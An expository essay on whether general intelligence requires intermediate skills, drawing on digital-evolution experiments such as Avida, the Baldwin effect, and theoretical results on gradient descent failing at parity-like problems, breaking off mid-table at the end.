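# Whether general intelligence needs intermediate skills or can be learned from nothing

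## What the dispute is about and what counts as nothing

General cognition is the ability to acquire and carry out skills across many kinds of task, including tasks unlike any in a system's training or an animal's ancestry. Humans have a good deal of it and can learn algebra and air traffic control, though their ancestors were never selected for either. This ability took nearly four billion years to evolve, through organisms that could do far simpler things, and the simpler abilities gave those organisms a net reproductive advantage in the environments of their time.

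Researchers who build learning machines disagree about what follows from this history. Some think that general cognition needed the simpler skills and that machine learning will have to go through something comparable. Others think that a learner with enough computation can develop general cognition from an almost empty start. The dispute is about whether intermediate skills, or stepping stones, are necessary. These are abilities that are rewarded in their own right and also put a harder ability within reach. Bootstrapping from nothing, the opposite extreme, means reaching general ability from random initial settings, without human data or tasks that people chose.

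### The two positions

The case for intermediate skills begins with how narrowly machines tend to learn. Training scores a system on particular tasks and does not directly reward success at any others. People once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each required much less. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses this record to argue for taking seriously a "hard paths" hypothesis, on which few environments lead a learner to general intelligence, against an "easy paths" hypothesis, on which many do. Biology also supports the case. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) observes that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hunt from the start, too soon for individual learning to explain much of either ability. *The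 Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) estimates that evolution took roughly a billion times as long as one person takes to become intelligent. If evolution accounts for most of intelligence, a machine that skips it needs another source for what it provided, and a graded series of tasks is an obvious candidate.

Those who favour an almost empty start can reply that evolution was one slow, undirected process, which shows one route to intelligence but not that it was the only one. Some of evolution's obstacles may not exist for machines. Speech is of little use until others can understand it, which made language hard to evolve, but a machine can begin with text that already exists. A reply to the Alignment Forum essay made this point and added that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had picked up many human-like concepts simply by learning to predict text. AlphaGo Zero,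 a Go program from the company DeepMind, studied no human games and began with random moves, yet it went on to win 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019 generalises from such cases that methods that exploit growing computation tend to overtake methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the lesson to the training data itself, which its system generates from a random start.

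### How machines learn

A neural network is an arrangement of simple units whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a number for how badly the network is doing. Gradient descent is the usual method. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

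θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Because the method uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, it can settle where every small step increases the loss, even if other weights would give a much lower loss.

Zador describes the three classic ways of extracting structure from data. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as a picture with the label "giraffe". In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the system looks for regularities in them. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text counts as unsupervised because the answer is already in the text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward that depends on how well the action worked. In self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a system generates its own opponents, problems or data for training.

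Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe one version as a loop. Draw a task τ from a task distribution p(τ), which fixes the set of tasks and the probability of each. Let the task produce a sequence of symbols. Adjust the weights so that the network assigns higher probability to each symbol given the ones before it. After enough rounds the network can work out from the opening of a fresh sequence which task it faces, with no further change to its weights, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. A network that trained to perfection would predict the next symbol x<sub>t</sub> with probability

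Σ<sub>τ</sub> p(τ | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>) p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>, τ)

This is an average over tasks, each weighted by its probability given the sequence so far. A task with zero probability in p(τ) gets zero weight in this average, however well it fits the new data. The breadth of the task distribution therefore matters a great deal, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call designing this distribution a key challenge.

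Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it has seen data. Zador gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. But a polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, and four data points leave one of them free, so such a curve can pass through all four points and continue with 42 or any other number. Only a preference for simpler curves favours 10. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does well on the problems people care about does so because its bias suits those problems.

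### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Counting the tasks a machine does well is a poor measure of general cognition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at a task. He measures this efficiency over a stated scope of tasks, relative to the system's priors (what it knew or assumed at the outset), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new situations.

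His reason is that developers can supply a program's skill themselves. They can write their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, or add training data until the system has met something close to every situation. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that answers each new input with the stored response to the most similar old one. With unlimited samples from a video game, the table would play that game well, but its skill would not carry over to a different game. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below championship level had found ways to beat it reliably.

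Chollet's formal scheme separates skill from the ability to acquire it. An intelligent system interacts with a task and produces a skill program, which then faces new situations without further help from the system. A high test score measures the skill program, not whether the system could produce another one for an unfamiliar task. Even a thousand good skill programs would not show that it could if developers had supplied separate data or hand-written code for each. The same reasoning is a problem for a naive version of the stepping-stone view, because training a machine on many intermediate tasks doesn't by itself show that the skills it gains help it learn the next task faster.

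On this account, generality comes in degrees, and humans do not have all of it. People are good at finding short routes through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest route. Oudeyer, in *Development, evolution and complex systems*, argues that human cognition is not general at all, because people are skilled at what their surroundings demand, such as reading social behaviour, and poor at solving differential equations numerically. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means, since both writers tie intelligence to a range of environments and hold that learning with limited resources requires biases.

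Chollet also judged the deep learning systems of 2019 to be similar to lookup tables, though he allowed that their successors might generalise more strongly. Those systems are now several generations old, and his measure does not depend on that judgement. A more lasting difficulty is that the boundary between priors and experience depends on when one starts counting experience. A language model's training text is experience if one starts from random weights, but prior knowledge if one starts when a user gives the trained model a new task. The same problem arises with animals, whose learning Zador describes as two nested loops, an outer one in which evolution sets inductive biases through the genome and an inner one in which an individual learns during its life. Someone who compares a child with an untrained network starts counting after the outer loop for the child but before it for the network.

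### What every learner starts with

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) writes cognition as a function of four variables, f(a, r, k, e): innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a bare minimum of a, and everything else would come from experience. Marcus argues that neither a nor r can be zero, and he bases the claim about a on the no-free-lunch theorem.

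For a modern learning system the inventory is longer. Its architecture determines which patterns the network can represent easily, and its optimiser (gradient descent or a variant) determines which of them training will find. The objective defines success. The inventory also includes the data and, for a system that acts, an environment whose rules determine what each action does. Designers select all of these, usually after trying others that worked less well, and this selection is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished system. The table gives the inventory for four cases. In the table, a transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and a universal language is a programming language that can express any computation.

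| Learner | Architecture and way of learning | Objective | Data, environment and rules | Source of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn animal | Brain wiring that grows from rules in the genome; built-in capacity to learn | Innate attractions, aversions and drives | A body, and physical and often social surroundings | Natural selection over hundreds of millions of years |
| AlphaGo Zero | Network suited to board patterns; built-in search through possible moves | Win the game | The board and rules of Go; games against itself | Researchers, most of whom knew Go well |
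| Language model trained on text | Transformer; gradient descent | Predict the next token | Text by human writers, filtered and mixed by developers | Developers, and indirectly everyone who wrote the text |
| Model trained only on random programs (Grau-Moya and colleagues) | Transformers and other standard networks; gradient descent | Predict the next symbol | Output of random programs in a small universal language, with limits on length and running time | Researchers who chose the language, the limits and the odds of each program |

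Every row gives the system something to start with, and these starting points differ in kind as well as in amount. Text carries traces of the skills of the people who wrote it, who already have general cognition. Random programs contain no such traces, but they also contain no facts. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world must come from contact with that world. Starting points vary even within game playing. Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or search. It received the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, which makes it closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented as starting *tabula rasa*.

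One could start with less than any row of the table. Hannun ranks research programmes by how much they assume, with ordinary machine learning at the end that assumes the most. Evolutionary algorithms assume less because they vary and select whole designs. Versions in which the rules of variation and selection can also evolve assume even less. The programmes that assume the least are simulations where the designer specifies something like an artificial chemistry and waits for self-replication to appear. Making fewer assumptions leaves fewer chances to build in a mistake, but it requires far more computation, much of it wasted on behaviour of no interest, and makes intelligence harder to recognise if it does emerge.

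Solomonoff induction is a theoretical candidate for an empty start. It is an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. No real computer can carry it out in full. It also needs a choice of reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a critical chapter, concludes from the no-free-lunch results that there is no universal learning method, "Bayesian or otherwise". In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) explicitly assumes that real data also come from some computation with random input, which is what lets training on random computations help with real data. This assumption is extremely broad but still a bias, and it is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem.

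What a learner starts with can be small and still have taken a long search to find. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte. By Zador's estimate, listing every connection in a human brain would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 37 bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> connections, so the genome can only carry rules for wiring. Selection over countless generations produced those rules. Designers also search for good starting conditions, on a smaller scale. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that changing the odds with which they drew random programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward formula after trying several at small scale, and they tuned training settings by checking predictions on real text and DNA, although their networks never trained on either. These choices supply far less information than a library of human writing,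 but they still give the learner outside information about what works.

### Three claims about intermediate skills

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that general intelligence requires intermediate skills, that these skills are helpful, and that they are required but a system can generate them itself.

The claim that general intelligence needs intermediate skills is too strong if it covers every possible learner, because a machine with unlimited computation could solve Go by trying every line of play, with no skills along the way. A more interesting version is that no learner can reach general cognition with a feasible amount of computation unless something rewards simpler abilities first. Human evolution fits this version but does not establish it, since nature offers a sample of one, as Hannun concedes of his own argument. A single machine that reached general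 cognition with feasible computation and no intermediate skills would refute it. Showing that the machine had no such skills would require examining its training run, because a network can acquire simpler abilities on the way to a harder one even if nobody set out to teach them.

The claim that intermediate tasks are helpful is weaker than the claim that they are necessary. It means only that a learner given these tasks reaches general intelligence sooner, or with fewer resources, than the same learner without them. Most people who think general intelligence can be learned from nothing could accept this. But if learning without the tasks takes a million times the resources, the difference between helpful and necessary has little practical importance.

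According to the claim that a system can make its own stepping stones, intermediate skills are needed but people don't have to supply them. Self-play is the standard example, since a program that plays against itself meets weak opponents while it is weak and stronger ones as it improves. Marcus's criticism of AlphaGo Zero doesn't refute this claim. He shows that the program started with a great deal, including the rules and a search method, but nobody gave it a syllabus of easier games. Under this claim, designers must still provide the machinery that produces the sequence, and it is an open question whether such machinery exists for abilities less clearly defined than board games. Researchers could test between the claims by giving the same learner the same amount of computation but fixing its opponents or problems in advance, so that they no longer adapt to it. If learning merely slows,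 the self-made sequence was helpful, but if learning stops, the sequence was necessary, at least for that learner and that amount of computation.

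## How selection builds a complex function from simpler ones

Natural selection favours a mutation, a copying error in an organism's genes, only if it helps its carriers reproduce now, whatever it might make possible later. Yet a complex function can depend on dozens of mutations and fail completely if one of them is missing. Darwin argued that such functions arise through many intermediate forms, sometimes with a change of use along the way.

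Going step by step helps because each useful mutation spreads before the next one occurs. A mutation starts in a single organism. If it is useful, that organism's descendants out-reproduce the others until nearly the whole population has it, and the second mutation can then occur in any of thousands of organisms that already have the first. If the first mutation brings no advantage, the second has to occur within the small and usually short-lived family that carries it.

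### The wait for five mutations

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied evolution in computer programs that copy themselves, and its settings can serve as a worked example. Each population held 3,600 programs. Each program's genome was a list of instructions, and each instruction had a probability of 0.0025 of being replaced by a wrong one during copying. There were 25 equally likely wrong instructions, so the probability of one particular change at one particular place was 0.0025/25, or 10<sup>−4</sup>.

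Suppose that a function needs five particular changes and that all five must occur in the same birth. The probability is (10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup> per birth. With 3,600 births in a generation, the expected wait is

1 / (3,600 × 10<sup>−20</sup>) ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> generations

Suppose instead that the changes can come one after another, each giving its carriers a 10% reproductive advantage. The next change needed appears 3,600 × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 0.36 times per generation. Many new mutants die out through bad luck. By a standard approximation, the chance that a mutant's line survives is twice its advantage, or 0.2. A successful mutant therefore appears about every 1/(0.36 × 0.2) ≈ 14 generations. Its descendants then need roughly 2 ln(3,600)/0.1 ≈ 164 generations to take over a well-mixed population. Five successive changes take about 5 × (14 + 164) = 890 generations,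 so the single jump takes some 30 trillion times as long.

The single-jump figure is a worst case because it assumes that organisms with only some of the five changes leave no descendants. If those changes do little harm, the organisms can survive for a while and pick up further mutations. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes a mathematical result by Iwasa and colleagues in which a population reaches a better type by way of a worse one that never becomes common. The wait without intermediate rewards can therefore be far shorter than 10<sup>16</sup> generations, but it still grows steeply with the number of unrewarded changes. With 26 possible instructions at each place, five places allow about 12 million combinations and 16 places allow about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

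### The Avida experiment

Lenski and colleagues ran their experiment in Avida, a software world of short programs. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26 and runs on its own simulated processor. It copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. The programs occupy cells on a grid, and each offspring replaces either its parent or a neighbour. Running an instruction uses one unit of energy, so programs that gain energy faster, or copy themselves in fewer steps, leave more descendants. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

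Organisms could get energy faster by computing logic functions. To do this, a program read one or two strings of 32 bits (zeros and ones), here called A and B, and output another string. It earned the reward only if all 32 bits were right, and only once in its life for each function. Only one instruction, nand, performed logic by itself. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. To compute any other function, a program had to combine nand operations with instructions that move data. The reward for a function doubled with each additional nand operation it required at minimum.

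| Fewest nand operations | Functions, with the condition for an output of 1 | Energy supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT (the input is 0); NAND (A and B are not both 1) | 2 |
| 2 | AND (both are 1); OR_N (A is 1 or B is 0) | 4 |
| 3 | OR (at least one is 1); AND_N (A is 1 and B is 0) | 8 |
| 4 | NOR (neither is 1); XOR (exactly one is 1) | 16 |
| 5 | EQU (A and B are the same) | 32 |

EQU is the hardest of the nine functions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Even the easiest were more than one mutation away from the ancestor.

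EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genomes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations faster. Zero successes in 50 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6% per run, and we don't know what much longer runs would have produced. The result therefore supports the claim that intermediate skills are necessary when computation is limited.

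Avida records every ancestor, so the researchers could see how EQU had evolved in the successful populations. In one population that they followed closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them eliminated the function. Of those 35, 22 were also used in simpler functions. One mutation completed EQU, but only because the other parts were already in place, most of them products of earlier mutations.

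No particular simpler function was indispensable. Lenski and colleagues ran ten populations in each of 36 more environments, which each withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved in at least one population in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. This 34% success rate was lower than the 46% with all the rewards, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In the original 23 successful populations, the parent of the first EQU organism always performed at least four simpler functions, but each of the eight was missing from at least one parent. Evolving EQU required some simpler functions, but many different combinations were sufficient. The minimum number is unknown because the experiment only tested removing one, two, or all eight rewards.

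### Harmful steps on the way

Biologists often picture evolution on a fitness landscape, where each possible genome is a location and its height is how well an organism with that genome reproduces. A population that only climbs will stop at the first peak it reaches, even if there is a higher one across a valley. The successful lineage in the close study took 111 steps to reach EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

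Most of the harmful steps did little harm, but step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had that genome, and one of them produced the mutation that gave rise to EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability, so EQU depended on that mutation. A harmful mutation came immediately before EQU in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of these EQU depended on it.

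These cases don't show whether harmful mutations make much difference over a long run. Covert tested this with a version of Avida that checked each mutant offspring before it joined the population and either cancelled any harmful mutation or replaced it with a different one. He ran both versions because cancelling reduced the total supply of mutations and replacing increased the share of lethal ones. After about 45,000 generations, with 50 populations per treatment, the populations without harmful mutations had significantly lower fitness in every version.

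Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, confirmed the long-term benefit and traced it to harmful mutations that let populations cross otherwise impassable fitness valleys. The benefit shrank or vanished when the researchers raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but it persisted when organisms could exchange genes. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, found a similar pattern in simulated RNA molecules, where initially harmful mutations became beneficial while still spreading. A path to a complex function can therefore include occasional short drops in fitness, but that is far from doing without intermediate rewards. A badly damaged lineage has little time to recover, and Covert and colleagues found that populations rarely crossed valleys, even though the crossings transformed their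 later evolution.

### Who set the rewards

The main objection to the Avida result is that the researchers chose what to reward. They rewarded a series of easier functions leading towards EQU, all of which a program could build from the same basic operation, and doubled the reward for each additional operation a function required. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, report that the rewards also had to be large. When they reduced the fitness effects to about 0.075 or less, no new functions evolved and organisms lost the ones they had. At about 0.2, half of the functions evolved.

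Some threshold is to be expected. At the error rate of the 2003 experiment, copying errors damage a function that depends on 35 instructions in about 8% of births, and selection cannot maintain the function if its benefit is much smaller than that. At a lower error rate, smaller benefits should be enough. Nelson and Sanford's result is still a useful qualification, because it means that an intermediate skill must bring a large enough benefit for selection to maintain it against the same copying process that produced it.

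Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved without them. The theory predicts that complex functions evolve where simpler ones are useful, and the researchers tested this by running the experiment with and without rewards for simpler functions. They also specified only which outputs were rewarded with energy, not how to compute them. The 23 populations that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach it, and they did so with many different programs. There is some reason to expect the mechanism to apply to living things. O'Neill (2003) reports in *Digital Evolution* that when Lenski used digital organisms to repeat an earlier study of how mutations interact in bacteria, the results matched.

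This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it does not show that natural environments, or those used to train machines, usually contain such a convenient series of rewards, since people built the one in Avida.

### Old parts in new roles

The simpler functions in Avida were the same kind of function as EQU, but in nature an intermediate may have no obvious connection to what it later makes possible. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed the word "exaptation" for a feature that helps an organism now but that selection built for a different role, or that had no role at first. They kept "adaptation" for features that selection built for their current role. One of their examples, taken from Darwin, is the open seams in the skulls of young mammals. The seams make birth easier, but young birds and reptiles have them too and only have to get out of an egg, so the seams did not originate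 as an aid to birth.

A feature can change roles more than once. Gould and Vrba illustrate this with a common account of how birds evolved, without vouching for its details. In this account, feathers first kept an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and these feathers, with further changes to the skeleton and nervous system, made flight possible. The black heron now also uses its wings to shade shallow water while it fishes. At each stage, selection improved the feature for its use at the time, and the improvement happened to provide something necessary for the next use. Bone may have begun as a store of phosphate in the skin and become a skeleton much later. A protein that helps mammals make milk sugar evolved from an enzyme that kills bacteria.

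Not all biologists find the term "exaptation" useful. A blog post, *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), argues that a penguin's wing is a modified older structure and that a change from flying to swimming needs no special term. Both sides accept that structures change function, so the disagreement is about vocabulary.

This history is discouraging for anyone designing a series of intermediate tasks, because resemblance to the goal is a poor guide to which abilities will turn out to be useful. A breeder who wanted flight and scored each animal by how far it flew would have seen no value in feathers that only kept it warm. This problem is one motive for novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a goal.

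### Learning in place of intermediate rewards

Learning can help selection build a function that has no value until it is complete, which selection alone seems unable to do. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. The idea dates from the 1890s and is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin. Animals first learn a useful behaviour during their lives, and over many generations selection can make it innate, although parents don't pass on what they have learned.

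Each organism in the simulation has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. One arrangement, out of 2<sup>20</sup> or about a million, is useful, and all the others are equally worthless. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. In the standard setting, where the useful network has every connection in place, a 1 is right from birth, a 0 is wrong for life, and a ? leaves a switch that the organism must set by learning. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene is 1 with probability ¼, 0 with probability ¼, and ? with probability ½. Learning is pure guesswork: an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and stops if it hits on the useful network. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on guess g as

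w = 1 + 19(1 − g/1000)

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the whole network has a fitness of 20. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine stretches of genes from two parents, without mutation, and inherit any ? genes in their unlearned form.

An organism with ten genes right and ten left to learning has a 1/1,024 chance of success on each guess, and about a 62% chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses. With only five genes left to learning, it needs 32 guesses on average, and its fitness is about 19.4. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. Among organisms without a 0, those with more genes already right have higher expected fitness, so selection can favor each step toward the full set instead of only the full set itself. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to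 a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

Hinton and Nowlan's populations learned the useful network after producing far fewer than 2<sup>20</sup> organisms, while evolution without learning never solved the problem. But many learnable (?) genes remained, because an organism with a few of them does almost as well as one with none. Fontanari and Santos therefore object that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. They ran the model until every organism was genetically identical. The fully innate network took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They extrapolated from easier cases to estimate that the probability without learning is about 9 in 100 million.

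The simulation gives no explicit intermediate rewards, but a partly built network still helps its owner by giving it a chance of earning the full reward. Learning still requires a large search. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible networks, though most are wasted on organisms that carry a 0. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is worthwhile because a guess takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism. Evolution and learning share the search here, and theorists have gone further by proving that a formal model of evolution is equivalent to a class of learning algorithms.

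The result depends on three assumptions. The useful network must stay the same across generations. The starting population needs plenty of ? genes, since Fontanari and Santos found that when these are rare, learning reduces the chance that the innate network takes over. The problem must also be small enough for guessing to succeed sometimes, because with a fixed population size and number of guesses, the chance of an innate solution eventually falls exponentially as the number of genes increases.

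Every organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation starts with the ability to recognise the useful network when it finds it. This is the simulation's most demanding assumption, and they state it in a footnote. Without this ability, an organism would go on changing its switches and lose the network again. The ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, so evolution would have to produce it in some other way.

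## Why learning algorithms fail without intermediate signals

Gradient descent can improve a network only if the loss slopes towards a better network. Some problems have very simple solutions but almost no such slope, so a network can train for millions of steps without doing better than chance. In several cases, theorists have worked out why this happens and how much a signal for partial progress would help.

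### No free lunch and its limit

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to be a general reason why learning from nothing must fail. Suppose a learner has seen some labelled examples and must predict the label, 0 or 1, of ten new inputs. Those ten can be labelled in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways. If all of these are equally likely whatever the earlier examples were, a prediction for any one input is right in exactly 512 of them. Every method, including one that always answers 0, therefore scores 50% on average.

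The no free lunch theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, and most labellings have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so nearly all strings have almost no pattern, but such strings are very uncommon among the data people want to learn from. On data with more structure, a general preference for simple answers is enough to make learning possible.

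The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a learner needs intermediate skills. A better reason is that gradient descent fails on some problems that have short, simple answers.

### Parity

Picture a row of d switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of certain switches are up. The learner sees random settings of the switches, and whether the lamp is lit, but nobody tells it which switches matter. This is the parity problem. In symbols, the correct answer for an input x of d zeros and ones is

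y = (−1)<sup>v·x</sup>

where v is a list of d zeros and ones that marks the inputs that matter. The answer is 1 if an even number of the marked inputs are 1, and −1 if an odd number are.

The solution, v, is only d bits long, and finding it takes little data. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a program that knows the problem is a parity can solve for v by elimination, as in school algebra. With 100 switches, 110 random examples are nearly always enough if every label is correct.

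Gradient descent has trouble learning parity because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a random one. Suppose a guess about which switches matter is right for 99 of 100 switches. Flipping the remaining switch changes either the predicted answer or the true answer, but not both, so the two agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient has the same defect. If the network's output is p(x) and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

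∇L = E[p∇p] − E[y∇p]

where E is the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on v. It measures how the correct answers correlate with the changes in output that small changes in the weights would cause. There are 2<sup>d</sup> possible parity functions, and any two of them are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations with all of them together add up to at most G², a bound on the average squared size of ∇p. The average share of one parity function is then at most

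G² / 2<sup>d</sup>

With 30 inputs, this is about a billionth of G². The gradient is almost the same whichever switches matter, so following it provides almost no information about which ones do. The bound holds for every architecture, however deep or wide the network.

In the accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent any parity function of its inputs. Accuracy fell as they added inputs, and at around 30 the network did no better than chance within a reasonable time. The theory predicts that the number of steps gradient methods need grows exponentially with the number of inputs if each gradient has a tiny error, far below the precision of a computer's arithmetic. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, computes gradients from a few examples at a time, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020)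 points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity function from a list of such gradients. So although the 2017 result is strong evidence that ordinary training fails, it does not prove that SGD must.

### Hints about an intermediate concept

Networks can also fail to learn tasks that people find easy. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) designed 64-by-64-pixel images, each with three pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) in random places. Each shape could be rotated or doubled in size. The network had to answer whether all three were the same shape. The task combined recognising each shape with comparing the results, but the training labels gave only the final answer.

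Every standard method they tried stayed near chance, including support vector machines, decision trees and ordinary neural networks. They then built a network in two parts. The lower part looked at each of 64 patches of the image separately, and the upper part combined its outputs. In one version they trained the lower part with hints, labels for the shape in each patch, before training the upper part on the question itself. The journal version, by Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), gives these error rates on new images:

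| Network | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The two-part network needed hints only briefly. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, it still got 39% of new images wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio then continued training without hints, and by the 18th further pass it made no errors. The hints had moved the weights to a point from which ordinary training could succeed. Gülçehre and Bengio connected this with human culture, suggesting that people, too, would rarely discover high-level abstractions alone and depend on hints from others who already have them.

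But the table also shows a network improving a great deal without hints, and a larger, carefully tuned version reached 6.7% error. Both two-part networks needed a layer that rescaled the lower part's outputs, and without it neither did better than chance. Engineering therefore mattered as well as hints, and better engineering later made the hints unnecessary. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (Ramapuram and Webb, 2018) reports 100% accuracy on the problem with a generic model. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) covers a version with two pentominoes, in which networks were tested on shapes absent from training. Its theory distinguishes "lazy" networks, which mostly reweight the features they began with, from "rich" ones, which develop new features. Rich networks needed far fewer training shapes, and sufficiently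 rich ones learned the task with no curriculum.

The difficulty of learning parity-like combinations is harder to remove with better engineering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each with one line sloping up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Trained only on the final answer, the network learned with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When it was also given a label for each slope, it learned within 2,500 steps. Gülçehre and Bengio had suspected that their networks were getting stuck in something like a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss. In their own experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found instead that the useful part of the gradient was too small to distinguish from the noise. They proved that in an idealised version of the task, this part shrinks exponentially as the number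 of images grows.

An easier version of the same task can also supply the missing signal. *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet, a standard image network of the time, stayed at chance when trained directly on a task with random board positions. It reached 86% accuracy when it was first trained on easier versions and kept the weights from them.

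### Staircases and leaps

These experiments show that intermediate signals can help, but not how much help a given problem needs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proposed a measure of this, the leap, in *SGD learning on neural networks*. It applies to functions of many inputs where only a few affect the output.

If each input is 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> is the parity of four inputs. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products, each with a coefficient. When these products are put in some order, each one introduces a certain number of new variables, and one of these numbers is the largest. The function's leap is the smallest value this largest number can take across all possible orders.

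The product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> alone introduces four variables at once, so its leap is 4. The sum

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>

introduces one variable at a time, so its leap is 1. Such a function is called a staircase. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d<sup>max(leap − 1, 1)</sup> steps and a total computing time of about d<sup>max(leap, 2)</sup>. With 100 inputs, of which the learner doesn't know which four matter, this gives:

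| Function to learn | Leap | Steps of SGD | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
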